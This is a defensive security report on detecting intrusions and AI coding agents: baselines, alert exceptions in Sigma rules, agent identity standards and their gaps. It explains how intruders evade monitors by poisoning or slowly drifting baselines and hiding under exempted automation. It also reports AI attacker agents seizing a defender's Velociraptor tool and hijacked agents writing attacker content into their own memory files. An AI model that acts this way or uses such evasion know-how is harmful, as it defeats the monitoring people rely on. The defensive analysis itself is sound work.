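Every detector that stayed near the budget missed three types of data theft in the simulation. Two involved reading whole tables from a database, and the third was a jump in the amount of data copied between sites. Each attack appeared in only one log, as a volume that no baseline tracked.

Canale added baselines by hour of the day for the rows each account read from each table and for the bytes copied between sites. With these, the recommended detector found 29 of the 39 cases and raised no additional false positives. A version that ignored the hour found 24 and raised ten false alerts, all on backups, which copy about 30 times as much data as daytime traffic.

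Using the hour helped only with copying between sites, where the hourly version found seven of 14 cases and the other version found two. The two versions did equally well on table reading, each finding 22 of 25 cases, probably because the hourly baseline needs five earlier values from the same hour and a 36-hour run contains each hour at most twice. Until it has enough values, the baseline uses the account's other hours, then other tables and other readers. For table reads, the experiment therefore supports measuring volume but hardly tests whether the hour matters.

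Canale wrote these baselines after seeing which attacks the detectors had missed, so the result shows that baselines can catch attacks already known to be missed, but not that they would catch unfamiliar ones. In longer runs with late records and organizational changes, the baselines found 17 of 27 cases.

### Common novelty, larger fleets and real logins

Rarity weighting fails when harmless activity keeps producing the same signal as an attack. In another experiment, Canale had attackers run new malicious programs while employees installed new harmless ones. Fusion found 70 percent of these attacks when employees installed no new programs, but only 5 percent when they installed 300 per working day.

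The formula explains the drop. If each new program sets off the "never seen" rule once, f is 300 and the signal keeps only about 3 percent of its score. Even if each signal started with the maximum score, reaching a risk of 0.7 would take 37 of them in quick succession.

False positives barely changed, from 38.0 to 38.5 a day. A team that judged its detector by the number of false alerts would not have noticed that the detector had stopped detecting this kind of attack. Across 343 devices, 300 new programs a day is less than one per device, a rate that a coding agent that compiles its own tools could easily exceed.

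A separate model that classified each new file by its content restored recall to 95 percent, with 1.6 false positives a day. But it raised 57 a day when the harmless software came from build tools absent from its training data.

When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, false positives from rarity-weighted fusion rose only from 31 to 34 a day. But in a version that also sent severe rule matches straight to analysts, recall within the budget fell from 62 to 32 percent, because each attack had to outrank ten times as much harmless activity. The loss may be smaller in practice, because the budget stayed at ten and a company that grew tenfold would probably also hire more analysts.

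Canale ran the detectors on real login records from Los Alamos, which cover 12,425 users according to *Lateral Movement Detection via Time-aware Subgraph Classification on Authentication Logs* (2024). Novelty signals produced 32,000 alerts a day, or about two and a half per user. At that rate, the baselines found 37 percent of the 169 attack cases. If each alert took five minutes to review, a day's alerts would require more than 300 people working full shifts.

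Rarity weighting did not make this signal useful. Because the signal fires 32,000 times a day, the weighting divides its score by about 3,200. Fusion raised three alerts a day and found no attacks. After Canale added a model of which users and computers usually connect, one correct alert appeared, with evidence from 19 of the 169 cases.

Most new connections on that network were harmless. After the first week, 509,128 links between users and computers appeared for the first time, of which 511 belonged to the test attackers. A detector that flagged every new link would be right about once in a thousand alerts. The records also came from a single kind of log, so fusion had no other signal to combine with the newness of a link.

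Ho and colleagues saw the same problem at Dropbox. Even after they filtered out routine automation, alerting on every combination of source, destination and account with no recent history would have produced more than 24,000 alerts in 15 months, or about 53 a day. Their detector, Hopper, avoids most of these by looking for a sequence of logins in which somebody switches to another person's credentials and reaches a machine that their own account can't access. It scores how unusual the sequence is only when the logs leave it unclear whether this happened. The best earlier detector would have produced nearly eight times as many false positives to find as many attacks.

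In *Detecting malicious logins as graph anomalies*, Powell (2019) modeled each privileged account's daily pattern of logins between machines. This also produced far fewer false positives than flagging logins only because they were new. A first login to a server is weaker evidence of an intrusion if the server fits the account's usual pattern.

### New jobs and changing workloads

A new backup job has no past activity to compare against. The company can hold back alerts while the detector learns, which leaves the job unwatched, or accept alerts on nearly everything it does. It can also compare the job with similar accounts. SRI suggested group and default profiles for NIDES, and Canale's volume baselines fall back on other accounts that read the same table. This works only if the new job behaves like those accounts. A company's first backup account would appear to be stealing data if compared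 with the sales staff who read the same database.

Existing jobs also change, which can add false positives and reduce detection. When Canale simulated a service launch, a reorganization and a holiday, false positives from plain baselines rose from 317 to 393 a day. Those from rarity-weighted fusion rose only from 30 to 35, because one new signal is usually not enough to trigger an alert, but its recall within the budget fell from 49 to 44 percent.

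### AI agents that do the same job differently

To measure how much an AI agent's behavior varies between runs, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, recorded which commands Codex ran, which files it used and which hosts it contacted on 77 tasks, three times each. For each of these categories, they measured the similarity of two runs, A and B, as

similarity = Σ min(p_A, p_B) / Σ max(p_A, p_B)

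where p is the share of a run's activity that involved one particular command, file or host. Two runs with the same shares score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0. They then averaged the three categories.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the average similarity was 0.60 across three runs of the same task and 0.30 when the three runs came from two very different tasks. A task therefore produces a recognizable pattern, but much of the activity varies even when the task, agent and model are the same.

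In one task, the agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. All three runs succeeded. In the third, the agent ran the download tool curl 32 times and contacted Bing, DuckDuckGo and the publication database dblp. It had not used curl or contacted any of these sites in the first two runs, so a novelty rule trained on those runs would have flagged all of this activity.

Learning what is normal is usually harder for a company than it was in this experiment, because a company's baselines cover accounts rather than tasks. A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a bug in the morning and move a database in the afternoon. The 0.30 result is closer to that situation, but may still be too high because each mixed set included two runs of the same task.

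*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends measuring normal variation by repeating a task with the same model version, configuration, tools and starting memory. By that logic, a company would have to measure again whenever the vendor updates the model. *Skynet* (2026) describes a detector that learns several patterns of normal agent work instead of one average. This suits an agent with several jobs, but each additional pattern gives a hijacked agent another way to look normal.

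Baselines are more promising for agents that have their own account and a narrow purpose. Microsoft's *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection* suggests watching for calls outside an agent's normal hours, sudden jumps in the amount of text it processes, and data sources it has never queried. An agent that answers questions about invoices, for example, has little reason to open the payroll database. A coding agent that runs under a developer's account has no separate history to compare against.

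### Intruders who become part of the baseline

A detector can also learn an intrusion as normal. Abnormal AI, a security vendor, quotes a warning from the US standards agency NIST about "inadvertently including malicious activity within a profile" during training. If an intruder is already copying 100 GB at 14:00 every day when the company starts recording the backup account's activity, the baseline for that hour becomes 110 GB. The theft then gets a z-score of zero, and a rule that also flags unusually low values would raise its first alert on the day the theft stopped.

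It is unclear how often this happens. Canale doesn't score attacks that begin during the learning period, so the simulation gives no estimate. The same problem arises with insiders. SRI noted in its slides on NIDES that, for them, abuse may be normal from the start.

Attackers can also stay within the usual range. *From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) tested the statistical detector in OpenSearch, a log search product, on 75 login scenarios. The detector missed 74.5 percent of the anomalous ones (38 of 51), and its accuracy implies that it flagged none of the 24 normal ones. It found three of 20 borderline cases, in which the suspicious behavior was less obvious. The test was small and artificial, but it shows that a detector that raises few alerts may be missing suspicious activity.

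One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues expected that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal activity. The interviews also suggested that hand-written signatures of known threats had historically worked better than general anomaly detection. Canale's signatures did worse than fusion within the budget, but this doesn't contradict the interviews, because fusion used hand-written rules as well as baselines.

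A patient intruder can also move the baseline. SRI warns in its slides of attackers who slowly shift to a new norm or widen the normal range. In the backup example, suppose the detector uses the past 30 days and the intruder raises the traffic at 14:00 by 10 percent a day. After 29 days, that traffic has grown from 10 GB to more than 150 GB. Ignoring random variation, z never rises above about 2.4, because the growing volumes raise both the mean and the standard deviation.

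A baseline fixed before the theft began would have raised an alert on the tenth day, when the total passed 25 GB. It would also raise an alert every day after a legitimate change that tripled the volume, until someone reset it. SRI suggested tests for long-term trends, which could catch the slow increase without fixing the baseline, but a steadily growing business produces the same trend.

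## Exempting known automation from a rule

Even with good baselines, a team will keep getting alerts about programs it already knows, such as the monthly update. The quickest fix is an exception, which is an allowlist entry that stops a rule from alerting on a named account, program, machine or activity. The rule then ignores everything that matches the entry, including an intruder's activity.

Many alerts are candidates for exceptions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite measurements by Yang and colleagues from a security operations center that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Of the alerts, 0.01 percent were true attacks and 49 percent were correct matches on activity with a legitimate business reason.

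The alternatives to an exemption are usually worse. The security team rarely has the authority to remove the program that causes the alerts. A more precise rule takes time to write, and the records may contain nothing that distinguishes the program from an attack. Lowering the rule's severity does not reduce the number of alerts, and deleting the rule removes all of its detections.

### How an exception changes a rule

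In the Sigma format, an exception is a second condition that must be false. A rule that fires on "selection" becomes one that fires on "selection and not filter". For example, one public rule detects the deletion of important scheduled tasks, including those of Microsoft's Defender antivirus. Defender's upgrades delete and recreate its tasks, so in December 2022 a maintainer added a filter for account names that end in "$", which belong to computers rather than people. The rule no longer fires on Defender's upgrades, but it also misses an intruder who deletes the tasks under the computer's account.

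A maintainer can also add a value to an existing list. Another rule detects programs that access the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials. In November 2021 a maintainer added one Windows program to the rule's list of exempted programs and changed nothing else in the file. Of the added exceptions that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran detected in the public Sigma rules, 31 percent were of this kind. These additions are easy to overlook because the structure of the rule stays the same.

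### What an exception can be keyed on

| Key | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The management server | It covers everything on that machine, and the address may later pass to another one |
| Account | The update service account | Anyone with the password is exempt too |
| File path | The backup program's folder | An intruder who can write to the folder can run a program from it |
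| Signer | Programs signed by an AI company | A signature identifies who made a program, not who is using it |
| Parent process | Anything the deployment tool starts | It covers an intruder's commands if they go through the same tool |
| Command line | Commands that contain a certain text | An intruder writes the command and can include the text |
| Target | The 400 Windows servers | It hides attacks on those servers |
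| Time | The second Sunday, 02:00–04:00 | An intruder can wait, and urgent jobs fall outside the window |

Most of these weaknesses matter less when an exception requires several keys to match. A Sigma filter applies only when all its keys match, but any one of the values listed under a key is enough to match it, so adding keys narrows the filter and adding values to a key widens it.

The protection can vary a lot between file paths. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied 5,336 path values from exceptions that maintainers added to the public Sigma rules over nine years. They classified each value by whether an intruder would need special permissions to match it and whether it covered one file or a wider area.

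| What an intruder needs | Names one file | Covers a folder or broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| No special permissions | 50.5% | 12.3% |
| Permission to write to a protected folder | 18.4% | 13.3% |

An ordinary program could match 64.1 percent of the exception values just by having the right file name. Many exceptions consist only of a file name, such as chrome.exe, which any program can use. Others include a system folder but accept any text before it, so they also match a copy of that folder structure inside a user's own folder.

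Exempting a protected folder is safer, although an intruder with administrator rights can use everything the exception covers. One Sigma rule detects programs that load a Windows library for working with shadow copies (snapshots of a disk). Backup software loads this library routinely, and ransomware loads it just before encrypting files. For 15 months, the rule's exceptions named individual programs. In October 2022, a maintainer exempted all of Program Files and added a comment telling users to replace the folder with the exact applications they run, such as their backup software. The exception was still in the rule three and a half years later, and also in the copy used by any company that hadn't read the comment.

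Command lines don't give this protection, because intruders write their own. In the Sigma exceptions, the exempted command-line text has a median length of 19 characters, and a fifth of the texts are shorter than eight. A short text can still be precise, so length alone doesn't show that an exception is too broad.

Exempting software by its code signature works better for installers than for tools that run other people's instructions. The genuine installer for an AI company's desktop program does roughly the same thing every time, but PowerShell carries Microsoft's signature whether an administrator or an intruder typed the command.

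### One deployment account under three exceptions

The monthly update can set off the sequence rule up to 400 times. The company could exempt the update account in at least three ways.

| Exception | Keys | What an intruder holding the account could do without triggering the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | The account | Log in from any machine to any server at any hour, and download and run anything |
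| Medium | The account and the management server | The same, but only after gaining control of the management server |
| Narrow | The account, the management server, the 400 servers, the two-hour window and the hash of the update script | Run the approved script on those servers during the window |

A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and it changes whenever the file does. The broad exception applies for all 720 hours of a 30-day month and covers machines the update never touches, such as the payroll database. The narrow exception applies for two of those hours, or about 0.3 percent of the month.

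The narrow exception still has a gap. The script downloads an installer, and if an intruder has replaced that installer, the script's hash stays the same. The company can add the installer's hash to the exception, but it then has to change the exception for every update.

Narrow exceptions also bring back some false positives. If the server team installs an urgent patch on a Wednesday, all 400 alerts return. If the company adds 30 servers, it gets up to 30 alerts a month until someone extends the list. The security team could avoid the Wednesday alerts by adding an exception for that day before the work starts, but the server team would have to tell them about the patch first.

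All three exceptions affect only the sequence rule, so other rules may still detect the intruder. Since August 2024, Sigma has also supported applying one exception to many rules. This saves work, but a broad exception for the update account would hide the intruder from every rule that uses it.

### What exceptions gained and lost in a simulation

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* provides a rare measurement of both effects, using Canale's simulated company. The correlation rules match suspicious events, consult tables such as the on-call schedule, and count repeated events. One version of the detector recorded which rules fired on harmless activity during the first 12 hours, then exempted each person, device or service from the rules it had set off.

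| Detector | False positives a day | Recall, all alerts | Recall within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation rules | 4,310 | 69% | 0% |
| Correlation rules with exceptions | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion with exceptions | 11 | 63% | 63% |

The exceptions removed almost 99 percent of the rules' false positives and about 13 percent of their detections. Recall fell by nine points, or about 32 of the 359 attacks scored over ten runs. But a team that could handle only ten false positives a day would have found about half of the attacks with the exceptions and none without them.

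Fusion lost no recall, probably because rarity weighting gives a rule's remaining signals more weight once the exceptions suppress its routine matches.

Exceptions could cause a rule to miss more attacks by a real intruder than it did in the simulation. The simulation placed its attacks without regard to the exceptions, whereas an intruder may look for service accounts with wide permissions. Those accounts also cause many false positives, so they are more likely than most to have exceptions.

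Attacks also occurred during the learning period. Each run contained 52 attacks, or 520 in all, and Canale scored only the 359 that began after the first 12 hours. About 16 attacks per run must therefore have begun while the detector was learning its exceptions. Canale writes that the detector learned these exceptions from "benign activity", which suggests that the simulator's labels were used to exclude the attacks. A real team has no such labels, so it may exempt an intruder who is already there, just as a baseline can learn an intruder's activity as normal.

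A second result looks much worse for exceptions, though they may not be the only cause. Canale set the rules and exceptions using 16 types of attack, then added ten new types. The rules with exceptions found 85 percent of the attacks of the original types but only 22 percent of the new ones. Canale treats this drop as a cost of tuning on known attacks, and both the rules and the exceptions were tuned that way.

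The published figures limit how much of the drop the exceptions can explain. Exceptions can only remove alerts, and they cost nine points of recall across all attacks. The 26 types were about equally common, so ten of them made up about 38 percent of the attacks. Even if every lost detection belonged to a new type, the loss there would be

9 × 26/10 ≈ 23 points

Without exceptions, the rules would therefore have found at most about 45 percent of the new attacks, still 40 points below the 85 percent. At least 40 points of the 63-point gap must therefore come from the rules rather than the exceptions. For example, no correlation rule covered the three volume-based data thefts among the new types, so there was no alert for an exception to suppress.

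### Intruders inside trusted automation

An intruder has good reason to work through a company's own automation, which already has the permissions and network access an attack needs. If the company has also exempted that automation from a detection rule, the rule won't flag what the intruder does through it.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory example of this. AI agents imitated five state-backed hacking groups on two simulated networks, each with an AI defender that had a 30-minute head start. The attackers succeeded in all ten experiments on the company network. In eight, they took over the defender's Velociraptor, a tool for managing and investigating many computers from one place, and used it to control compromised machines. Nothing in the attackers' instructions about the groups suggested this.

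Claude Opus 4.6 played every attacker, so the eight cases may partly reflect that model's tendencies. Balassone and colleagues also weren't testing exceptions, but a company that exempted everything its management tool did would have received no alerts about the commands the attackers sent through it.

Real attackers have used stolen publishing rights in a similar way. Elastic describes a campaign that used stolen tokens, which are digital keys that let a program act for a user, to put malicious code into other software packages by the same developer. The first wave included more than 46,000 malicious packages. Because the tokens were genuine, an exception for releases under a developer's own token would also have covered the malicious ones.

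A build pipeline can run an outsider's code even without a stolen password. Elastic warns about a setting in GitHub Actions, a widely used build service, that can give code from an untrusted copy of a project access to the original project's secrets. Researchers at the security company Orca demonstrated the problem on projects maintained by Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Because the outsider's code runs under the usual account, build machine and parent process, an exception based on those three keys would match it, though an exception that also listed the secrets the job normally reads might not.

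Exceptions based on identity are weakest against intruders who can issue themselves valid identity tokens, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

Public rules add another risk because anyone, including an attacker, can read their exceptions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied only the text of the rules, so they don't know whether attackers have used any particular exception. They cite an experiment by Uetz and colleagues, who found ways around nearly half of the widely used rules they tested on a real company network.

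### Whether to suppress or raise alerts from coding agents

Exceptions for coding agents are harder to write because an agent's commands vary between runs. The simplest approach is to match on the parent process, but an exception for everything Claude Code starts would also cover a Claude Code session that an attacker had hijacked. Security companies disagree about whether a link to an AI tool should make an alert more or less urgent.

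Fishbein argues that the most valuable step for most security teams is to tune old rules so that a developer running a coding agent doesn't trigger a highest-severity alert. Analysts who treat everything an agent does as a possible intrusion will wear themselves out and be less likely to notice a public tunnel or a copied keychain.

Sophos also expects to adjust some rules for known agents, but wants other rules to keep firing on actions it considers risky no matter who performs them, such as decrypting browser passwords.

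Elastic (2026) escalates alerts involving AI tools instead of suppressing them. When Elastic's endpoint software raises an alert, the rule *Elastic Defend Alert from GenAI Utility or Descendant* checks whether an AI tool is among the processes that led to the activity. If so, it creates another alert with critical severity and a risk score of 99. Elastic does this because such activity can result from hidden instructions that hijack the agent, a malicious add-on skill, or a compromised software supplier.

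Intezer's data give little support for treating an alert as critical just because it is linked to an AI tool. The few real attacks among its AI-related alerts were mostly phishing emails, which don't have a coding agent among their parent processes. On similar alerts, Elastic's rule would mainly raise the priority of those caused by ordinary development work and unsafe habits. But Intezer found no attacks by customers' own agents, so its data can't show how useful the rule would be against a hijacked agent.

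The February 2026 version of Elastic's rule excludes alerts from four named rules, three of which already deal specifically with AI tools. It recognizes most AI tools by process name, which is a weak identifier because programs can be renamed. If an exception suppresses alerts for any program called "claude", an intruder can hide by using that name. A rule that raises alerts for the name would instead draw attention to the intruder, who could still avoid it by renaming a real AI tool.

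The companies disagree less than they seem to, because they are partly discussing different alerts. Intezer's examples of noise include a genuine installer flagged as ransomware and a search for free ports that connected only to the developer's own computer. A company can exempt the installer by signer and product, and the port search by target, without exempting everything a coding agent does.

An alert for decrypting browser passwords is a poor candidate for an exception because a browser skill and a password thief can use the same command. Isolating the agent, as Fishbein recommends, is safer. An exception can then cover the agent's activity inside the isolated environment, while the rule still applies to the developer's own browser.

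### Keeping exceptions narrow and current

Exceptions accumulate because adding one solves an immediate problem and removing one doesn't. In nine years of changes to the public Sigma rules, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted 1,642 revisions that added exceptions and 304 that removed them. They estimate that 86.7 percent of exceptions are still in force after three years. Of the exceptions that maintainers removed, about three quarters were removed within the first year.

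They suggest this happens because analysts review a rule when it fires, and an exception stops it from firing on the exempted activity. Maintainers also didn't remove exceptions any sooner when the rule was the only one covering an attack technique. Of 71 exceptions on such rules, 63 were still in force.

An automatic test produced the counts. One of the two researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 83 percent of the additions they could judge were genuine. The Sigma maintainers serve many companies, so a single company may manage its exceptions better or worse than they do.

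A review can start with the broad exceptions that anyone can match. In the Sigma rules, these account for 657 of the 5,336 path values. Another 984 name one file in a protected folder and can probably be left alone. One maintainer has already replaced five exceptions for bare file names, including chrome.exe and firefox.exe, with three full paths.

Each exception needs an owner who knows why it exists and can tell whether the reason still applies. For the monthly update, the owner is the Windows server team listed in the automation inventory. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also propose an expiry or review date, so that someone has to decide whether to keep the exception. If the update's exception expired every three months, the server team would have to confirm it four times a year. The system should warn the team beforehand, because if the exception lapses unnoticed, the update will again trigger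 400 alerts in one night.

The company can also keep recording exempted matches without sending them to analysts, much as Sophos does with its silent rules. With Sigma, the team could run a second copy of the rule without the exception and only store the results. The update normally produces 400 matches on the second Sunday, so 460 matches that day, or five on a Thursday, would be worth investigating. If no matches appear for three months, the job has probably ended and the team can remove the exception.

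Finally, the team should replay known attacks after each change. Canale did this with a simulated company that a nightly job could regenerate. The test fails if a detector's result is more than three standard deviations worse than its average over ten earlier runs. This margin allows for random variation, but it can also make the test miss real losses. For one detector, the reference recall was 0.76 ± 0.04. If 0.04 is the standard deviation, recall could fall to 0.64 before the test failed, so the test could miss a loss as large as the nine-point one that exceptions caused in the correlation rules.

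Replaying the same recorded attacks before and after adding an exception removes much of this variation, so any attack the rule no longer detects can be traced directly to the exception. At least one replay should use the exempted account and machine, because an attack from an ordinary laptop would still trigger the rule and the test would pass without exercising the exception.

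## Verifying which program is behind the activity

A company that makes an exception for the update account is assuming that the update program is using it, not an intruder with a stolen password. The company can make this assumption safer by giving each program an identity that others can't easily copy. This takes some work, which would be unnecessary if analysts could recognize a program by studying its behavior closely enough.

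### The behavioral-twin argument

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, published in November 2026, Jérémy Canale and Fabien Soulis argue that behavior isn't enough. They describe a running program p by two sets of observations:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

For a program p, the identity part, ι(p), contains every string that names software or a service, such as a product name, signer name or host name. The behavior part, β(p), contains everything else a monitor can see, including which process started which and the number, timing and volume of connections. Programs a and b are behavioral twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

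A detector that uses only behavior gives the same verdict for two programs that behave identically. If one is an AI agent and the other is an ordinary script, the detector either flags both, raising a false positive on the script, or flags neither and misses the agent.

Canale and Soulis call this statement trivial, and it follows almost entirely from the definition. Its practical importance depends on how often real programs come close to being twins. Real agents and automation may differ in timing or volume. For example, a language model's answer arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command soon after the answer ends. The argument doesn't rule out a detector that uses such details, and Canale and Soulis leave building one to future work.

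### A test with twelve agents and nine harmless workloads

A test of simpler detectors on one Windows laptop included 12 synthetic agents, most of which kept open both a command shell and a connection to a real AI service. The agents used invalid keys, so they received no model responses. The test also included three AI components that weren't agents, such as a script that contacted a model but had no tools.

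Three of the nine harmless workloads were twins, which ran the agents' scripts but connected to two software package indexes and a Microsoft interface instead of a model. Five were ordinary developer tasks, such as installing a package. The last was a loop of Git commands in a shell that had inherited a setting for an AI service.

Canale and Soulis compared four ways of detecting AI agents. A behavior-only rule flagged any interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell, directly or through another process. A broader rule flagged any program that did this. The third method used a list of known program names, and the fourth was their own tool, Agent Detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider and reads configuration settings. They ran the comparison five times, and the table lists a program as flagged if a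 detector caught it in most runs.

| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List of program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behavior rule for interpreters | 9 | 4 |
| Behavior rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavior rules flagged all three twins, as well as a package installation that downloaded code and ran it through a shell. Outside the prepared test, the broader rule also flagged the laptop's code editor and Windows Explorer.

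Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its reliability. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and the score came after Canale and Soulis had corrected the detector in response to failures on four agents and one harmless workload. Nine harmless workloads are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A detector that flagged 28 percent of such workloads would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the nine (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

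Each scan also took place within seconds of the agent's start, when the remote service is easiest to identify. Anthropic has its own address range, so Agent Detector can recognize a connection to it at any time. OpenAI and three other providers in the test share addresses with unrelated sites. The tool can identify these only by finding the provider's name in the DNS cache, a temporary record of the names that Windows has recently looked up. In a six-minute experiment, it identified the provider in 168 of 288 scans, but in none of the scans after 295 seconds. The tool normally scans once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent that opens one connection to such a provider and keeps it open.

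Agents that connect only occasionally are hard to catch, even when they use a recognizable address. In 40 scans at random times, Agent Detector found such an agent 15 times. It missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one that reached its model through an unlisted relay, and one inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine on the laptop. The tool can itself cause false positives, because endpoint software may flag it for reading other programs' memory.

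The test distinguishes AI agents from other software, but that is only part of what an analyst needs to determine whether the company authorized the activity behind an alert. An intruder's copy of Claude Code on a developer's laptop connects to the same service as the developer's own copy. If the intruder's agent runs on an outside machine, the company's laptops may have no connection to an AI service.

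### Accounts, credentials and signatures

Agent Detector infers a program's identity from what it can observe. An early version accepted the publisher's name in a program's signature without verifying the signature, so anyone could have put an AI company's name on a program. A company can require proof of identity from its own automation.

The first step is to give each job its own account. If the monthly update, the nightly backup and the inventory tool share an account, a login to the payroll database could come from any of them, and their baselines can't be separated. Separate accounts fix this, but they don't stop an intruder with a stolen password.

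Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe stronger protection for AI agents. Their document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. They treat an agent as a workload, a running program that needs an identity of its own, and propose combining standards that already exist for other workloads. A deployment job could use the same method:

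1. The job starts, and an identity service checks facts such as where it runs, which software it contains and what started it.
2. If the checks pass, the service issues a credential that contains the job's unique name and an expiry time and is tied to a private key.
3. The job presents the credential to the database it needs and proves that it holds the private key.
4. Before the credential expires, the service repeats the checks and issues a new one.

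Many programs still use an API key, a fixed string that works for anyone who has it. Kasselman and colleagues call using API keys an antipattern for agents because a key doesn't show who is using it, often lasts a long time and is hard to replace.

Short-lived credentials help more against slow intruders than fast ones. If an intruder copies a one-hour credential at a random moment, it has 30 minutes left on average. It will have expired by the time somebody buys it a week later, but a fast intruder can use it to reach hundreds of servers within minutes.

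Signed requests partly solve this problem. The program signs each request with its private key, and the receiving service checks the signature. An intruder who finds a credential in a log file can't sign new requests without the key. The intruder might still resend an old signed request, so Kasselman and colleagues recommend short lifetimes and a unique number for each message. A company can also keep the key in a security chip, which makes the key much harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the machine may still be able to use the chip to sign requests.

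The draft's most useful feature for coding agents may be an access token that can identify the agent in one field and the person it works for in another. A database log could then show that Codex made a request on a particular developer's behalf, so the agent would have a history separate from the developer's. This works only for services that accept such tokens. A command the agent runs on the laptop still appears under the developer's Windows account.

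A company can also use containers to identify which program ran a local command. If it runs a coding agent only in a container with its own account and network address, it can attribute activity from that container to the agent even when the program's name is just "python". However, isolation can hide activity from telemetry, as the WSL 2 result shows. Canale and Soulis expect the same problem with containers, so the company should collect records inside the container or where it connects to the network.

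### The state of agent-identity standards

As of December 2026, companies can buy agent-identity products, but the standards are unfinished. NIST, the US standards agency, is at the earliest stage of its work on them. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) asked for comments on how to identify agents, limit their access, record their actions and reduce the risk of prompt injection. The paper received more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announced a November talk by one of the paper's authors. NIST now plans a project to demonstrate the technology. In a post drawing on the comments, it notes that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades.

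The IETF is further along. Its working group on workload identity has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and continues it under a new name. The draft is informational and doesn't define a new protocol. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of the draft's origins, calls the problem an "assembly gap" because most of the necessary standards already existed. Some of the parts are still drafts. In September 2026, the group was discussing the last call for comments on one method of signing web requests, according to an IETF (2026) mailing list.

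Microsoft's identity service, Entra, already has a separate kind of identity for AI agents, which became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026). Administrators can look up an agent's owners, permissions and logins in Microsoft's admin center. Agents of the same type share a template, and Microsoft says that disabling the template shuts them all down. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, now automatically gives every new agent such an identity, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*.

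The identity also makes agents easier to find in some logs. Entra's audit log has a field called "agentType", and analysts can filter the login records for agents. But the activity log for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read mail, files and directory data, doesn't separate agents from other applications and users. A breadth rule that counts directory requests using that log alone therefore can't separate them either. Microsoft tells customers to combine the log with the login records.

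Microsoft (2026) reports that organizations have registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, the company's product for managing them. That figure covers only registered agents. A script that a developer recently wrote to call a model may have no identity except the developer's.

### Matching activity to a ticket or pipeline run

Once an analyst knows which program acted, they can check whether it was supposed to act at that moment by comparing the alert with a record of approved work. A change ticket describes a planned change, including the affected systems and scheduled time. A build server keeps a similar record of each pipeline run.

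Suppose an urgent Wednesday patch falls outside the update's exception and sets off 400 alerts. The server team's ticket lists the update account, the management server, the 400 target servers and a window from 14:00 to 16:00. A query can compare each alert with these four fields and group the matches under the ticket, so nobody has to widen the exception. If the account also logs in to 12 servers that aren't on the ticket, those 12 alerts stay outside the group.

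Matching activity to tickets by time alone would be a much weaker check. If tickets are open for 100 of the 720 hours in a 30-day month, an intrusion at a random time has a 14 percent chance of happening while one is open. An intruder who can read the ticket system can greatly improve those odds by acting when a ticket is open.

A run number is better evidence than a time window if it stays attached to the request. Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens, which a service can use to pass a request between its internal components. Each token has a unique number and is valid for only one transaction, whose details are fixed. Their paper also requires audit logs to record the agent, the person it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision and a number that links related events. With such logs, an analyst could trace an unusual database query to the run that caused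 it.

The draft applies the same principle to human approval. When a user clicks "approve" in an agent's own window, the agent must not treat the click alone as authorization. The approval has to go through a separate authorization server, which gives the analyst a record that the agent didn't write.

Ticket matching can cause false alerts when engineers start emergency work before anyone opens a ticket. It can also miss an intruder who is able to start a pipeline, because the run number is genuine. A match shows only that the run exists, so the analyst still has to check what started it.

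### Stolen credentials and hijacked agents

Identity checks work best against an intruder who has copied a credential and uses it elsewhere, but they do little against an attacker who controls the real agent, for example through prompt injection.

| Check | Copied credential on another machine | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Account name | Passes | Passes |
| Credential that lasts an hour | Passes until it expires | Passes |
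| Signed request | Fails without the private key | Passes |
| Ticket that names the source machine | Fails | Passes if the activity fits an open ticket |

Checking identity can distinguish a legitimate program from a malicious one that behaves the same way, because the two have different identities. But a hijacked agent keeps its identity, and its actions can also look the same as its ordinary work. When both match, a detector that uses only behavior and identity must treat the attack and the legitimate activity alike.

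*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis et al., 2026) shows how this happens in practice with agents that run on a user's computer and store their memory, instructions and settings there as files. An agent has to update some of these files in normal use, so an attacker who hijacks it can have it save harmful content that influences later sessions. The right program makes the change, under the right account, to a file it is allowed to edit.

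The team recorded the agents' activity with five sources of Linux telemetry. They compared 21 attacks in which the model wrote the attacker's content with 21 matching runs of the same tasks without an attack. From the records, they identified the changed file and traced the change to the agent in all 42 runs.

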